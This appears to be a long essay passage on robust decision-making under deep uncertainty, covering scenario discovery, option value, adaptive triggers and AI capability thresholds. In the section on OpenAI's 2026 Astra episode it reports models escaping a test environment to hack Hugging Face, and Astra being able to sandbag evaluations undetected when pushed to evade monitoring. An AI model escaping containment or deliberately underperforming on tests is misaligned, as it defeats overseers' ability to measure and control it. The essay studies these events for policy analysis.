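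Analysts then use the model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They don't claim that any of these futures is likely. The output is a version of the worked table with one column for each future.

A table that size is unreadable, so analysts use *scenario discovery* to find a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. Suppose the council tests its levee in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. The analysts notice that in 220 of the futures, the river peaks at least 30% above the record and builders have paved over most of the wetland upstream. The levee fails in 165 of those 220. *Density* is the share of the described futures that are failures, here 75%. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fit the description, here 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. Lempert adds a third test, that the description must have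 few enough conditions for people to understand it.

A computer does the searching, most often with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, PRIM starts with a box that contains every future and peels away one small slice at a time, choosing the slices with the fewest failures. This raises the density, but each peel may also discard some failures and lower the coverage, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. Another algorithm, CART, divides all the futures into separate regions and often does better on both measures, but researchers have generally found PRIM more useful for policy work.

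In Sacramento, California, Lempert and colleagues used scenario discovery to test a regional transport plan meant to meet goals for mobility, fairness and emissions by 2035. Three uncertainties best distinguished the futures in which the plan met all its goals from those in which it missed some: the fuel efficiency of cars, how much more people drive when the economy grows, and how much less they drive when driving costs more. Planners can therefore monitor these three instead of arguing about the others.

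The river town's council can now ask whether a record flood and a paved-over wetland are plausible enough to spend money on. It might raise the levee, or buy the wetland so that nobody can build there. The analysts then test the revised plan against the old futures and new ones chosen to try to make it fail. They repeat the cycle until the council runs out of affordable improvements or decides to accept the remaining failures.

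RDM can be used with more than one decision rule. Analysts often count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below some limit, which is robust satisficing applied to regret. Like minimax regret, this has the advantage of comparing each policy with the others, but one terrible future can't determine the choice by itself.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), whose 1,611 futures came up earlier, compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both, and neither. Standard economic theory favours a price on carbon, so they asked whether a subsidy was worth adding.

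In their model, many simulated producers chose among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. Producers learned about a new technology by using it or by asking others who had. Its cost could fall as more of them adopted it. A good technology could therefore fail to spread because everyone was waiting for someone else to go first, and a tax alone may not solve that problem.

The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert took a plausible range for each from economic research, and required every combination of inputs to reproduce economic growth and the mix of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000. A search algorithm then picked 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. Although all of them matched the same history, their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. This suggests that matching the past is weak evidence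 that a model's forecasts are accurate.

The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did better than the combination if climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily, and worse otherwise. Choosing the combination when the tax alone was better led to little regret, but choosing the tax alone when the combination was better led to a lot. Someone who thought serious climate damage or slow adoption was even moderately likely therefore had reason to want both the tax and the subsidy.

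Robalino and Lempert examined only a few of their model's 30 inputs closely. To check the rest, they used a computer to search for a plausible future that contradicted their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This check is more demanding than most policy studies attempt, though it was limited to one model.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year among seven American states, and a 1944 treaty promises another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) From 2010 to 2012, the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's largest dams, studied whether the river could meet these commitments until 2060.

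RAND helped them use RDM. The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for how managers would operate the system. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and tree rings, and others from climate models. The analysts ran each future through the Bureau's planning model, month by month. For the lower part of the basin, the main test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

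Scenario discovery reduced the lower basin's failures to cases where the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so states that disagreed about climate change could use the finding without having to believe a climate model.

The states and other interested groups then put together four packages of measures, including desalination, water recycling and conservation. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that emphasized the environment more cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but left the lake critically low more often. One package contained only measures that groups with different priorities agreed on. The states have since moved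 ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

No package was adequate in every future. In follow-up work at RAND, Bloom (2015) found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably fall short, and the region would need bigger changes such as new water prices and markets. Like the 47% in the worked table, his 30% is how likely a future must be before people should change their minds.

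The study shows that rivals can use RDM to agree on what threatens them. It doesn't show that they ended up with more water than an ordinary plan would have given them, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the study. Researchers have tested some of RDM's tools in laboratory and field experiments, but its developers say that it needs much more evaluation. RDM is also too expensive for many organisations, because someone has to build a model first.

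### What a model of AI would need

RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses RDM. In all three, engineers have long records and know a good deal about how the physical systems work, whereas AI is much harder to model.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, lists some of the uncertainties: China might blockade Taiwan or invade it, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might destroy its factories or keep them running, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips beforehand. The proposal suggests building a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of such futures. Research groups could adapt the model to test their own policies. Its author expects no major obstacles to applying a proven method in a new field.

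This seems too optimistic, because the relationships are hard to specify. A modeller would have to say how much requiring companies to report accidents reduces the chance of a worse one, how quickly firms replace workers once AI can do their jobs, and how rival governments respond when one slows down. The Colorado model was based on physical laws and a century of measurements. For AI, many of these quantities would be guesses, and the scores would be only as good as those guesses, as in the worked table.

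Existing models of AI progress offer a limited starting point. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found few independent models. Estimates of some inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, span orders of magnitude. Outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors. Forecasts can also change what they predict, since an optimistic one attracts money and talent that speed up development. A realistic model would have to include people's reactions to forecasts.

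RDM is designed to handle wide ranges, but a modeller still needs some way to exclude absurd combinations of values. Robalino and Lempert used fifty years of economic history to do this. An AI modeller could require each future to match the growth in computing power, test scores and company revenue since about 2012. That would exclude some combinations, but it would provide little guidance about a period in which AI systems do most AI research, because the record contains no such period.

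RAND researchers have also used games for problems of this kind, because games can help people explore a problem when they don't yet know which factors matter or how those factors are related. In each exercise in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people spent two hours playing senior American officials during an AI crisis. In four runs of one scenario, a huge cyberattack turned out to come from AI agents that nobody controlled. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Games can reveal a variable that a modeller might have left out, in this case how quickly a government can identify the attacker, but four runs can't show how often a policy fails.

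No one appears to have published a full RDM study of AI policy, with a simulation run across many futures, in 2025 or 2026, and the project proposal's author knew of nobody working on one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a pilot study that applies RDM's principles but uses human judgement instead of a computer model.

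They collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario they asked whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what harm it might do to others. They had time to rate 13 of the 65, each at most twice.

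The team then compared decision rules by counting the scenarios in which each capability passed a set of conditions, which makes the method a form of robust satisficing. The ability to mobilise government institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. (One rule is called "no-regret", but it means that a capability helps without causing serious harm, not that its regret is zero in the sense used above.) When the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, the order changed. Mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems passed in 32%, the highest share. A government that wants to be of some use in most crises would therefore invest in different capabilities from one that wants to end a few of them.

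Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, and they should, because they made the ratings themselves and covered a fifth of the list. Two of their other findings may matter more. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes. A government that had built most of them might therefore still fail, a risk that scoring each capability separately would not show.

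They also concede that giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because whoever compiles the list then decides the weights without saying so. If the government split the pathogen future in the worked table into three, one for each of three pathogens, and kept the same scores, the pathogen plan would do best in three of the six futures and general capacity in two. The pathogen plan's average would rise to 60, ahead of general capacity's 58.3, even though nothing about the world had changed. Maximin and minimax regret would give the same answers as before, since repeating a future doesn't change the worst score or the largest regret.

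Real lists have had this fault. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. Their own library leans towards severe crises because, when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they kept the worst. Most of its 28 scenarios also fit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. Users of such a list can check whether the ranking holds by merging the scenarios that call for the same response and counting again.

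## Is it better to wait and keep options open?

The decision rules compared so far assume that a government chooses once, now, from a fixed list of programmes. Often it could also wait. In two years it may know much more about whether AI helps people engineer pathogens, or how fast firms replace workers, and it could then pick the right plan instead of hedging. But the danger may arrive before the government has learned enough to choose.

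### Option value

Suppose the river town owns the wetland upstream, and a builder offers £100,000 for it. The wetland is worth either £40,000 or £140,000 as flood protection, with equal odds, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is £90,000, so a council that compares that average with the offer sells.

But the builder would still pay £95,000 next year. The council can therefore wait for the survey, then sell if the wetland proves to be worth little and keep it if it proves to be worth £140,000. Waiting yields £117,500 on average, which is better than selling today.

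Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If the council keeps the wetland, it can still sell it later, but it can't recover the wetland once a builder has paved over it. Keeping it therefore has an extra value that a comparison of averages leaves out. Economists call this *option value* (or, for Arrow and Fisher's version, quasi-option value). Here it is £22,500, the difference between waiting with a survey and waiting without one. This value doesn't depend on caution, since the council cares only about the average result.

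The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often. Both arguments depend on learning something while waiting. If the survey turned out to be useless, the council would have lost £5,000 by waiting and gained nothing.

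This reasoning uses probabilities, which people may not have. David Kreps, an American economist, started from people's choices instead. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), he considered someone who picks a menu now and an item from it later. For example, a person booking a restaurant for next month may not know whether they will want fish or steak, so they may prefer a restaurant that serves both to any that serves only one. If they knew which dish they would want, having the other on the menu would add nothing.

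Kreps assumed that a person never prefers a menu to a longer one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding fish to a menu is no improvement, adding fish to a longer version of that menu is no improvement either. He proved that such a person acts as if they had in mind a set of possible future states, s, and valued each menu M like this:

V(M) = Σₛ max {u(a, s) : a in M}

A menu's value is the sum of the values of the best item on it in each state. The person never has to list the states or give them probabilities.

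In this theory an extra option can't do harm, because it takes no resources to keep and the person trusts whoever will choose later. Either assumption can fail in practice. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant with no desserts. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this kind of preference in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). A company that expects pressure from its rivals may also have reason to limit its future choices.

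### When waiting beats building

Suppose a government can spend 100 on a defence that would avert a loss of 300 from a danger with a probability of 0.5. Building it now is worth 0.5 × 300 − 100 = 50.

The government could instead pay 10 for the ability to build after a warning, which might buy a finished design, a site and a trained crew. If the danger isn't coming, it spends nothing more. If the danger is coming and the warning arrives in time, the government spends 100 and averts 300. Let q be the chance that the warning comes too late. Waiting is then worth:

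0.5 × (1 − q) × 200 − 10 = 90 − 100q

Waiting wins only if q is below 0.4. The threshold changes a lot with the probability of the danger.

| Probability of the danger | Value of building now | Value of paying 10 and waiting | Waiting beats building if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −10 | 50 − 60q | q is below 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 − 100q | q is below 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 150 − 160q | q is below about 0.06 |

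Two officials might never agree whether the probability of the danger is 0.3 or 0.8. If only 5% of warnings come too late, both should wait. If 20% do, the more worried official should build at once and the other should still wait. Spending money on better warnings can therefore lead them to agree on whether to wait, even if more evidence about the danger might not.

Some of the example's assumptions favour waiting. If false alarms lead the government to build in a fifth of the cases where no danger is coming, the threshold at a probability of 0.5 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If there are no false alarms but a rushed defence costs 150 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.2. The example also assumes that the government can absorb the loss of 300, which isn't true of an irreversible harm.

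### Signposts, triggers and switching points

A government that waits needs to decide what it is waiting for. Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave described how to do this in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), and later writers developed their method into Dynamic Adaptive Planning. Planners start with a basic plan and ask what could make it fail. They deal with the near-certain problems straight away and hedge against some of the others. For the rest, they choose what to monitor (*signposts*) and decide in advance which observations will set off a prepared action (*triggers*).

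For the river town, the signpost could be the highest water level each spring, and the trigger two floods in five years that come within half a metre of the top of the levee. The prepared action would be to widen the levee onto the strip of land the council bought behind it. Planners can also prepare to reconsider the whole plan if events undermine its basic assumptions.

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) added the order in which to take actions. Each measure works until conditions change so much that it no longer meets its goals, which happens sooner in some futures than in others. A raised levee might be enough until 2070 if floods grow slowly, but only until 2045 if they grow fast. Planners draw the measures as lines on a diagram like a subway map, with stations where they can switch from one to another. They then look for a first measure that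 keeps open the later ones they might need.

A trigger has to come well before the point of failure, because the next measure takes time to build. If a sea wall fails once the sea has risen 60 centimetres and its replacement takes 20 years to build, a town where the sea is rising by one centimetre a year must start work at 40 centimetres. If the sea is rising by two centimetres a year, the town must start at 20. A trigger set during a period of slow change can therefore be much too late in a period of fast change, even if everyone measures correctly and acts at once.

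### The Thames Estuary

London has the best-known plan of this kind. A storm surge in 1953 killed 307 people in England, and the government then decided to build the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. The barrier came into use in 1982, nearly 30 years after the flood. When the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning for the rest of this century, it knew another barrier could also take decades.

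The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, assumes that the sea will rise about 90 centimetres by 2100. The planners also considered an extreme rise of 2.7 metres. Building for that at once would have been very expensive and probably unnecessary. But building only for 90 centimetres could have left London with defences that nobody could extend.

They instead arranged the possible measures in sequence. The agency would first maintain and raise the existing walls and banks. Later it could modify the barrier, build a new one downstream, or, in the worst case, close off the river permanently with a barrage and locks. The plan also includes keeping land free for a new barrier. Keeping that land free corresponds to the 10 in the worked example.

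The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, surge heights, river flow and the condition of the defences, and carries out a full review every ten years. After the first review, it brought some deadlines forward. The 2023 version of the plan calls for higher riverside defences upstream of the barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than before, and for a decision by 2040 on how to protect London at the end of the century.

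Even here the indicators can mislead. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, about as often as its operators think it can reliably close in a year. Most of those closures kept the tide out while the Thames drained after exceptional rain, but someone who only counted closures might have concluded that the sea had risen decades earlier than projected.

The plan has adapted well so far, but conditions have been easy. The sea rises slowly, gauges have recorded it for generations, and no government has yet had to fund a new barrier.

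### Capability thresholds as triggers

AI developers now have triggers too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

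A model reaches Critical for hacking if it finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turns them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Test scores are the signposts here, but a high score doesn't automatically trigger the response. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

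OpenAI also said it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Earlier versions were stricter about release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

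### OpenAI and Astra, August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems until it had secured them.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and testing.

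Ten days later the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, covered the report and included OpenAI's denial. The company said that the team still existed and that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups now handle the different dangers, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

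OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring was expensive because it used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

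The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

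The threshold had some effect. OpenAI told the public about a possible danger before it was certain, and it accepted delays that its competitors did not share. It is less clear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI's September account linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, and the company might have tightened security after such an embarrassment even without a framework.

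### Plans that assume control

Five months earlier, Mengesha (2026) had argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies assume developers will keep control of their models. Developers plan in detail how to stop a dangerous model from getting out, but say little about what they, governments and other companies would do if one did. Even very good prevention doesn't remove the need for a response plan. If safeguards stop 99% of serious incidents and the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%.

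Mengesha accepts that the policies contain firm commitments and clear triggers. But each company sets its triggers internally and separately for each danger, which leaves gaps. Mengesha finds no clear triggers or prepared responses for cases such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. The people who have to cooperate in such a crisis might be discussing it for the first time.

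His economic explanation is that a company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague rules also leave managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Without continued funding, monitoring becomes an occasional check that gives no early warning.

His remedy is a public registry of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could post bonds they would forfeit if their declared trigger occurred and they did nothing.

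The events of that summer partly support Mengesha's argument. OpenAI took weeks after the Hugging Face attack to define new security rules, so it was working out much of its response after the failure. A registry might have helped if its panel had thought of a model attacking another company. It would help less with an event nobody had listed, and companies could still file plans too vague to test. Mengesha claims that some of the next spending would do more good on the response, but he does not argue for moving money away from prevention, which he thinks still matters most for the gravest risks.

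### Why triggers fail

In the worked example, a warning failed only if it came too late, but a timely warning can also fail because the people in charge don't accept it or don't act on it. Suppose 90% of warnings come early enough, the people in charge accept 80% of those, and they act on 80% of the warnings they accept. Warnings then lead to timely action only about 58% of the time, so q is about 0.42, slightly above the point at which the government should have built the defence at once.

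The Hugging Face attack shows how a signal can be late. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that carried out the attack were still below the threshold for the strictest precautions when they broke into another company's systems, though the damage was limited. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, adds that developers have to run a model to test it, so it can do damage before anyone has a result. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem, because staff are supposed to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

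Measurements are also open to dispute. Astra scored 100% on one public hacking test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it wrote a new test using 20 recently disclosed flaws. A score that is too low would be more dangerous than one that is too high. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. A model that did this unprompted could score below a threshold even though its actual abilities exceeded it. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, which is reassuring only to the extent that those tests are reliable.

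One sensible response to doubtful measurements is to act when nobody can rule out the danger. OpenAI did this on 7 August, over three weeks before it confirmed the rating. This approach produces more false alarms, and Mengesha warns that these erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

The hardest problem is getting someone to act. Bilge points out that the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability. OpenAI reported pausing some of its work on Astra and continuing the rest under tighter security. The company could reply that on 7 August it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests, decided which safeguards were adequate, and would have borne the cost of a full halt. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework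 before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and it doesn't mention one in its announcements of Astra's rating and release.

In Kreps's terms, OpenAI had kept a long menu of options, including deciding what its own rule required. That is useful if the company knows more by the time it has to choose, but risky if the main change is in commercial pressure. One of the rules OpenAI introduced that August leaves less room for argument. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the danger is real.

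## Is robustness a sound rule of choice?

Robust satisficing, RDM and prepared triggers all help a government act without agreement on the odds. The philosopher John Broome, who has written widely on climate ethics, thinks governments should still use probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad quote his advice to keep maximising expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". On his view, officials should use their best guess when the evidence doesn't determine a probability.

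Broome defends this in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* (2012), where he points out that the axioms behind expected utility theory apply even without objective probabilities. The axioms are conditions on a person's preferences. One requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every outcome.

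The theory also takes disasters into account. In *A small chance of disaster* (2013), Broome explains that an unlikely catastrophe may be the most important consideration in a decision. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives counts as much as the certain loss of 100.

### When the best guess is wrong

The worked table of three programmes illustrates his critics' worry. As before, let p be the probability of the pathogen, with the rest spread evenly over the other three futures. Suppose the officials' best guess for p is 50%, but their evidence allows anything from 10% to 65%. At 50%, the pathogen plan has an expected score of 60 and general capacity about 58, so Broome's advice is to choose the plan. At 10%, the plan's expected score is 36 and general capacity's is 57, so the officials would be risking a loss of 21 points for an expected gain of less than two.

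According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry behind the emphasis on robustness is that the best policy under one guess about the probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

A defender of Broome could reply that the officials guessed badly. If they took the 10% figure seriously, they should have lowered their best guess. If 50% is their guess after considering everything, it already allows for the chance that the plan will disappoint.

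This reply assumes that one probability can represent everything the officials know. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity* objects that expected utility theory treats a probability pieced together from models nobody fully trusts the same way as one from a single well-tested model. For example, you might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses and to a bent coin you have never seen tossed. Many people would rather bet on the first coin. Under Broome's rule they have no reason to, and philosophers still disagree about whether that preference is a mistake.

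### Measuring a set of probabilities

Officials who won't settle on one probability estimate can keep every estimate the evidence allows. Philosophers sometimes picture this set as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion about the odds. The officials then need a way to turn those opinions into a decision.

Mogensen and Thorstad criticize several ways of doing this. If officials may choose any policy that at least one member ranks first, they may choose either the pathogen plan or general capacity, so the committee has hardly helped. If every member must rank a policy first, they can choose neither. If they judge each policy by its lowest expected score, they listen only to the most pessimistic member. A supporter of robustness wants the policy that *more* members expect to do well.

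But there are infinitely many probabilities between 10% and 65%, so nobody can count the members. The obvious alternative is to measure how much of the range favours each strategy. General capacity has the higher expected score when p is below about 47%, which is true in 67% of the range. But the officials could express the same opinions as odds, which run from 0.11 to 1 up to 1.86 to 1. The switching point is then 0.89 to 1, and general capacity has the higher expected score in only 45% of the range, so it loses its majority even though the officials have learned nothing new.

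Officials can sometimes compare the two policies without measuring anything. If an expected score of 50 is good enough, general capacity passes at every probability, because it scores at least 50 in all four futures. The pathogen plan passes only if p is at least a third. General capacity therefore passes at every probability where the plan does, and also at some where the plan fails. Officials need a measure only when each policy passes at some probabilities where the other fails.

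### Savage's argument

A measure that gives each part of the range a size looks very much like a probability. Starr acknowledged this when he proposed the domain criterion. He gave every assignment of probabilities equal weight and asked how likely a policy was to rank first under an assignment drawn at random. Probabilities that apply to other probabilities are called *second-order* probabilities.

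Leonard Savage had already pointed out the difficulty. Suppose an official is 60% confident that the right probability for the pathogen is 10%, and 40% confident that it is 65%. The official's own probability should then be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 32%. In general, if wᵢ is the weight on each candidate probability pᵢ, then:

P = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

This turns second-order probabilities into a single first-order one. Weighting every value from 10% to 65% equally gives 37.5%. Officials who thought they had avoided naming a probability have therefore named one, and could have used it to follow Broome's advice. They would still choose general capacity here, without needing a special rule to justify the choice.

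Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply to Savage's argument, which works if exactly one probability in the set is right and the official doesn't know which. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when the evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person would have no precise probability. On this view, the right response to the evidence is the whole set, and no single member is the correct one. A measure of the set can then describe its size without describing anyone's uncertainty. Similarly, forest may cover 30% of a country, but 30% is the probability of landing in forest only if someone picks a spot at random.

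They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and point out that researchers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. Measuring the set may also appeal to us only because we secretly treat the measure as a probability. Even if the reply succeeds, the officials still don't know whether to measure their range in percentages or in odds, and in the example that choice determines which programme wins.

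### Counting futures instead

Analysts who count futures, as most users of RDM do, cannot avoid the problem this way. The solution relies on the possibility that no member of a set of probabilities is true, but exactly one future will happen.

Ranking policies by the share of futures in which they are good enough gives the same result as treating every future as equally probable, scoring each policy 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure in each future, and ranking by average score. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta recognised in 1972 that their own early robustness measure worked this way. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of "smuggling in probabilities via the back door" harder to answer for this kind of ranking.

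This is why splitting one pathogen future into three changed the earlier result. The split doubled the pathogen's implicit probability, from one in four to three in six. Analysts who use a computer to generate thousands of futures make similar choices when they decide how to spread those futures across the possible values.

The counts can still be useful if analysts state the weights openly and test others. Robalino and Lempert did something like this when they mapped which climate policy was better at different probabilities of severe damage. This is a sensible use of probabilities, but it still depends on them. Maximin and minimax regret avoid the problem because neither involves counting futures.

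### Why settle for good enough?

A planner can seek robustness without settling for a "good enough" result. Under the domain criterion, the planner looks for the policy that is *best* in the widest range of cases. RDM's developers prefer to ask where a policy is satisfactory, and Mogensen and Thorstad look for a justification in voting theory.

They treat each probability assignment as a voter and each policy as a candidate. The domain criterion works like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing works like *approval voting*, in which voters choose every candidate they find acceptable.

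Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined carbon tax and technology subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins an ordinary election. Now suppose someone replaces it with two versions, one with a more generous subsidy. If its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%, although most voters still prefer either combination to the tax alone. Under approval voting, most people who accept one combination would presumably accept the other, so both would get about 60%.

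This matters more for policies than for politicians, because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. A subsidy could cover 10%, 11% or 12% of the cost of a new technology. The choice between a tax and a subsidy shouldn't depend on how many versions of the subsidy someone listed.

Approval voting gives this protection only if the standard for approval stays the same when the list of policies changes. RDM analysts usually define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the best policy available. Suppose the government in the worked table accepts a regret of up to 30. General capacity passes in all four futures, and each specific plan passes in two. A consultant then adds three crash programmes, one for each of the three crises. Each scores 95 in its own crisis and 0 in every other future.

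| Standard for a pass | General capacity, before and after | Pathogen plan, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of 30 or less | 4 futures, then 1 | 2 futures, then 2 |
| Score of 50 or more | 4 futures, then 4 | 1 future, then 1 |

The crash programmes raise general capacity's regret in each crisis to 35, just over the limit. The pathogen plan now beats general capacity, although no existing score has changed and each crash programme meets the limit in only one future. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret even though the outcome was catastrophic.

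Lempert and his colleagues use regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish later compared with what they could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad give that concern less weight than protection against vote-splitting. This seems right for catastrophic risks, but a fixed threshold ignores how far a score falls below it. With a threshold of 50, scores of 49 and 0 count as equally bad, which is strange when one is a setback and the other a disaster.

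The analogy is also not a full defence. Approval voting may be better than naming a single favourite, but other voting systems, such as comparing the policies two at a time, don't need a threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to their argument.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed another version of robust satisficing called *info-gap decision theory*, which grew out of work on mechanical reliability. According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the central question is how wrong someone's data and models can be while the decision still produces an adequate result. In *Managing innovation dilemmas*, an article for the website Integration and Implementation Insights, Ben-Haim recommends aiming for necessary outcomes "over the widest range of surprise".

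The planner starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then considers larger and larger errors in the estimate until the policy fails. The planner chooses the policy that can withstand the largest error. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and the theory's most persistent critic, writes the rule in nearly this form in his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*:

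α(d, û) = max {α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r* for every u in U(α, û)}

Here d is the decision, û is the estimate and u is a possible true value. U(α, û) is the set of values within a distance α of the estimate, r(d, u) is the result, and r* is the minimum acceptable result.

Suppose a labour ministry estimates that AI will replace most office workers in 10 years, but admits that it could take anywhere from one year to 50. It can afford one of two retraining programmes. The quick one is ready in five years, but its funding runs out after 15 years. The slow one takes eight years to set up and then lasts indefinitely. The quick programme works if the estimate is wrong by up to five years in either direction, while the slow one fails if the change comes more than two years early. Info-gap analysis therefore favours the quick programme.

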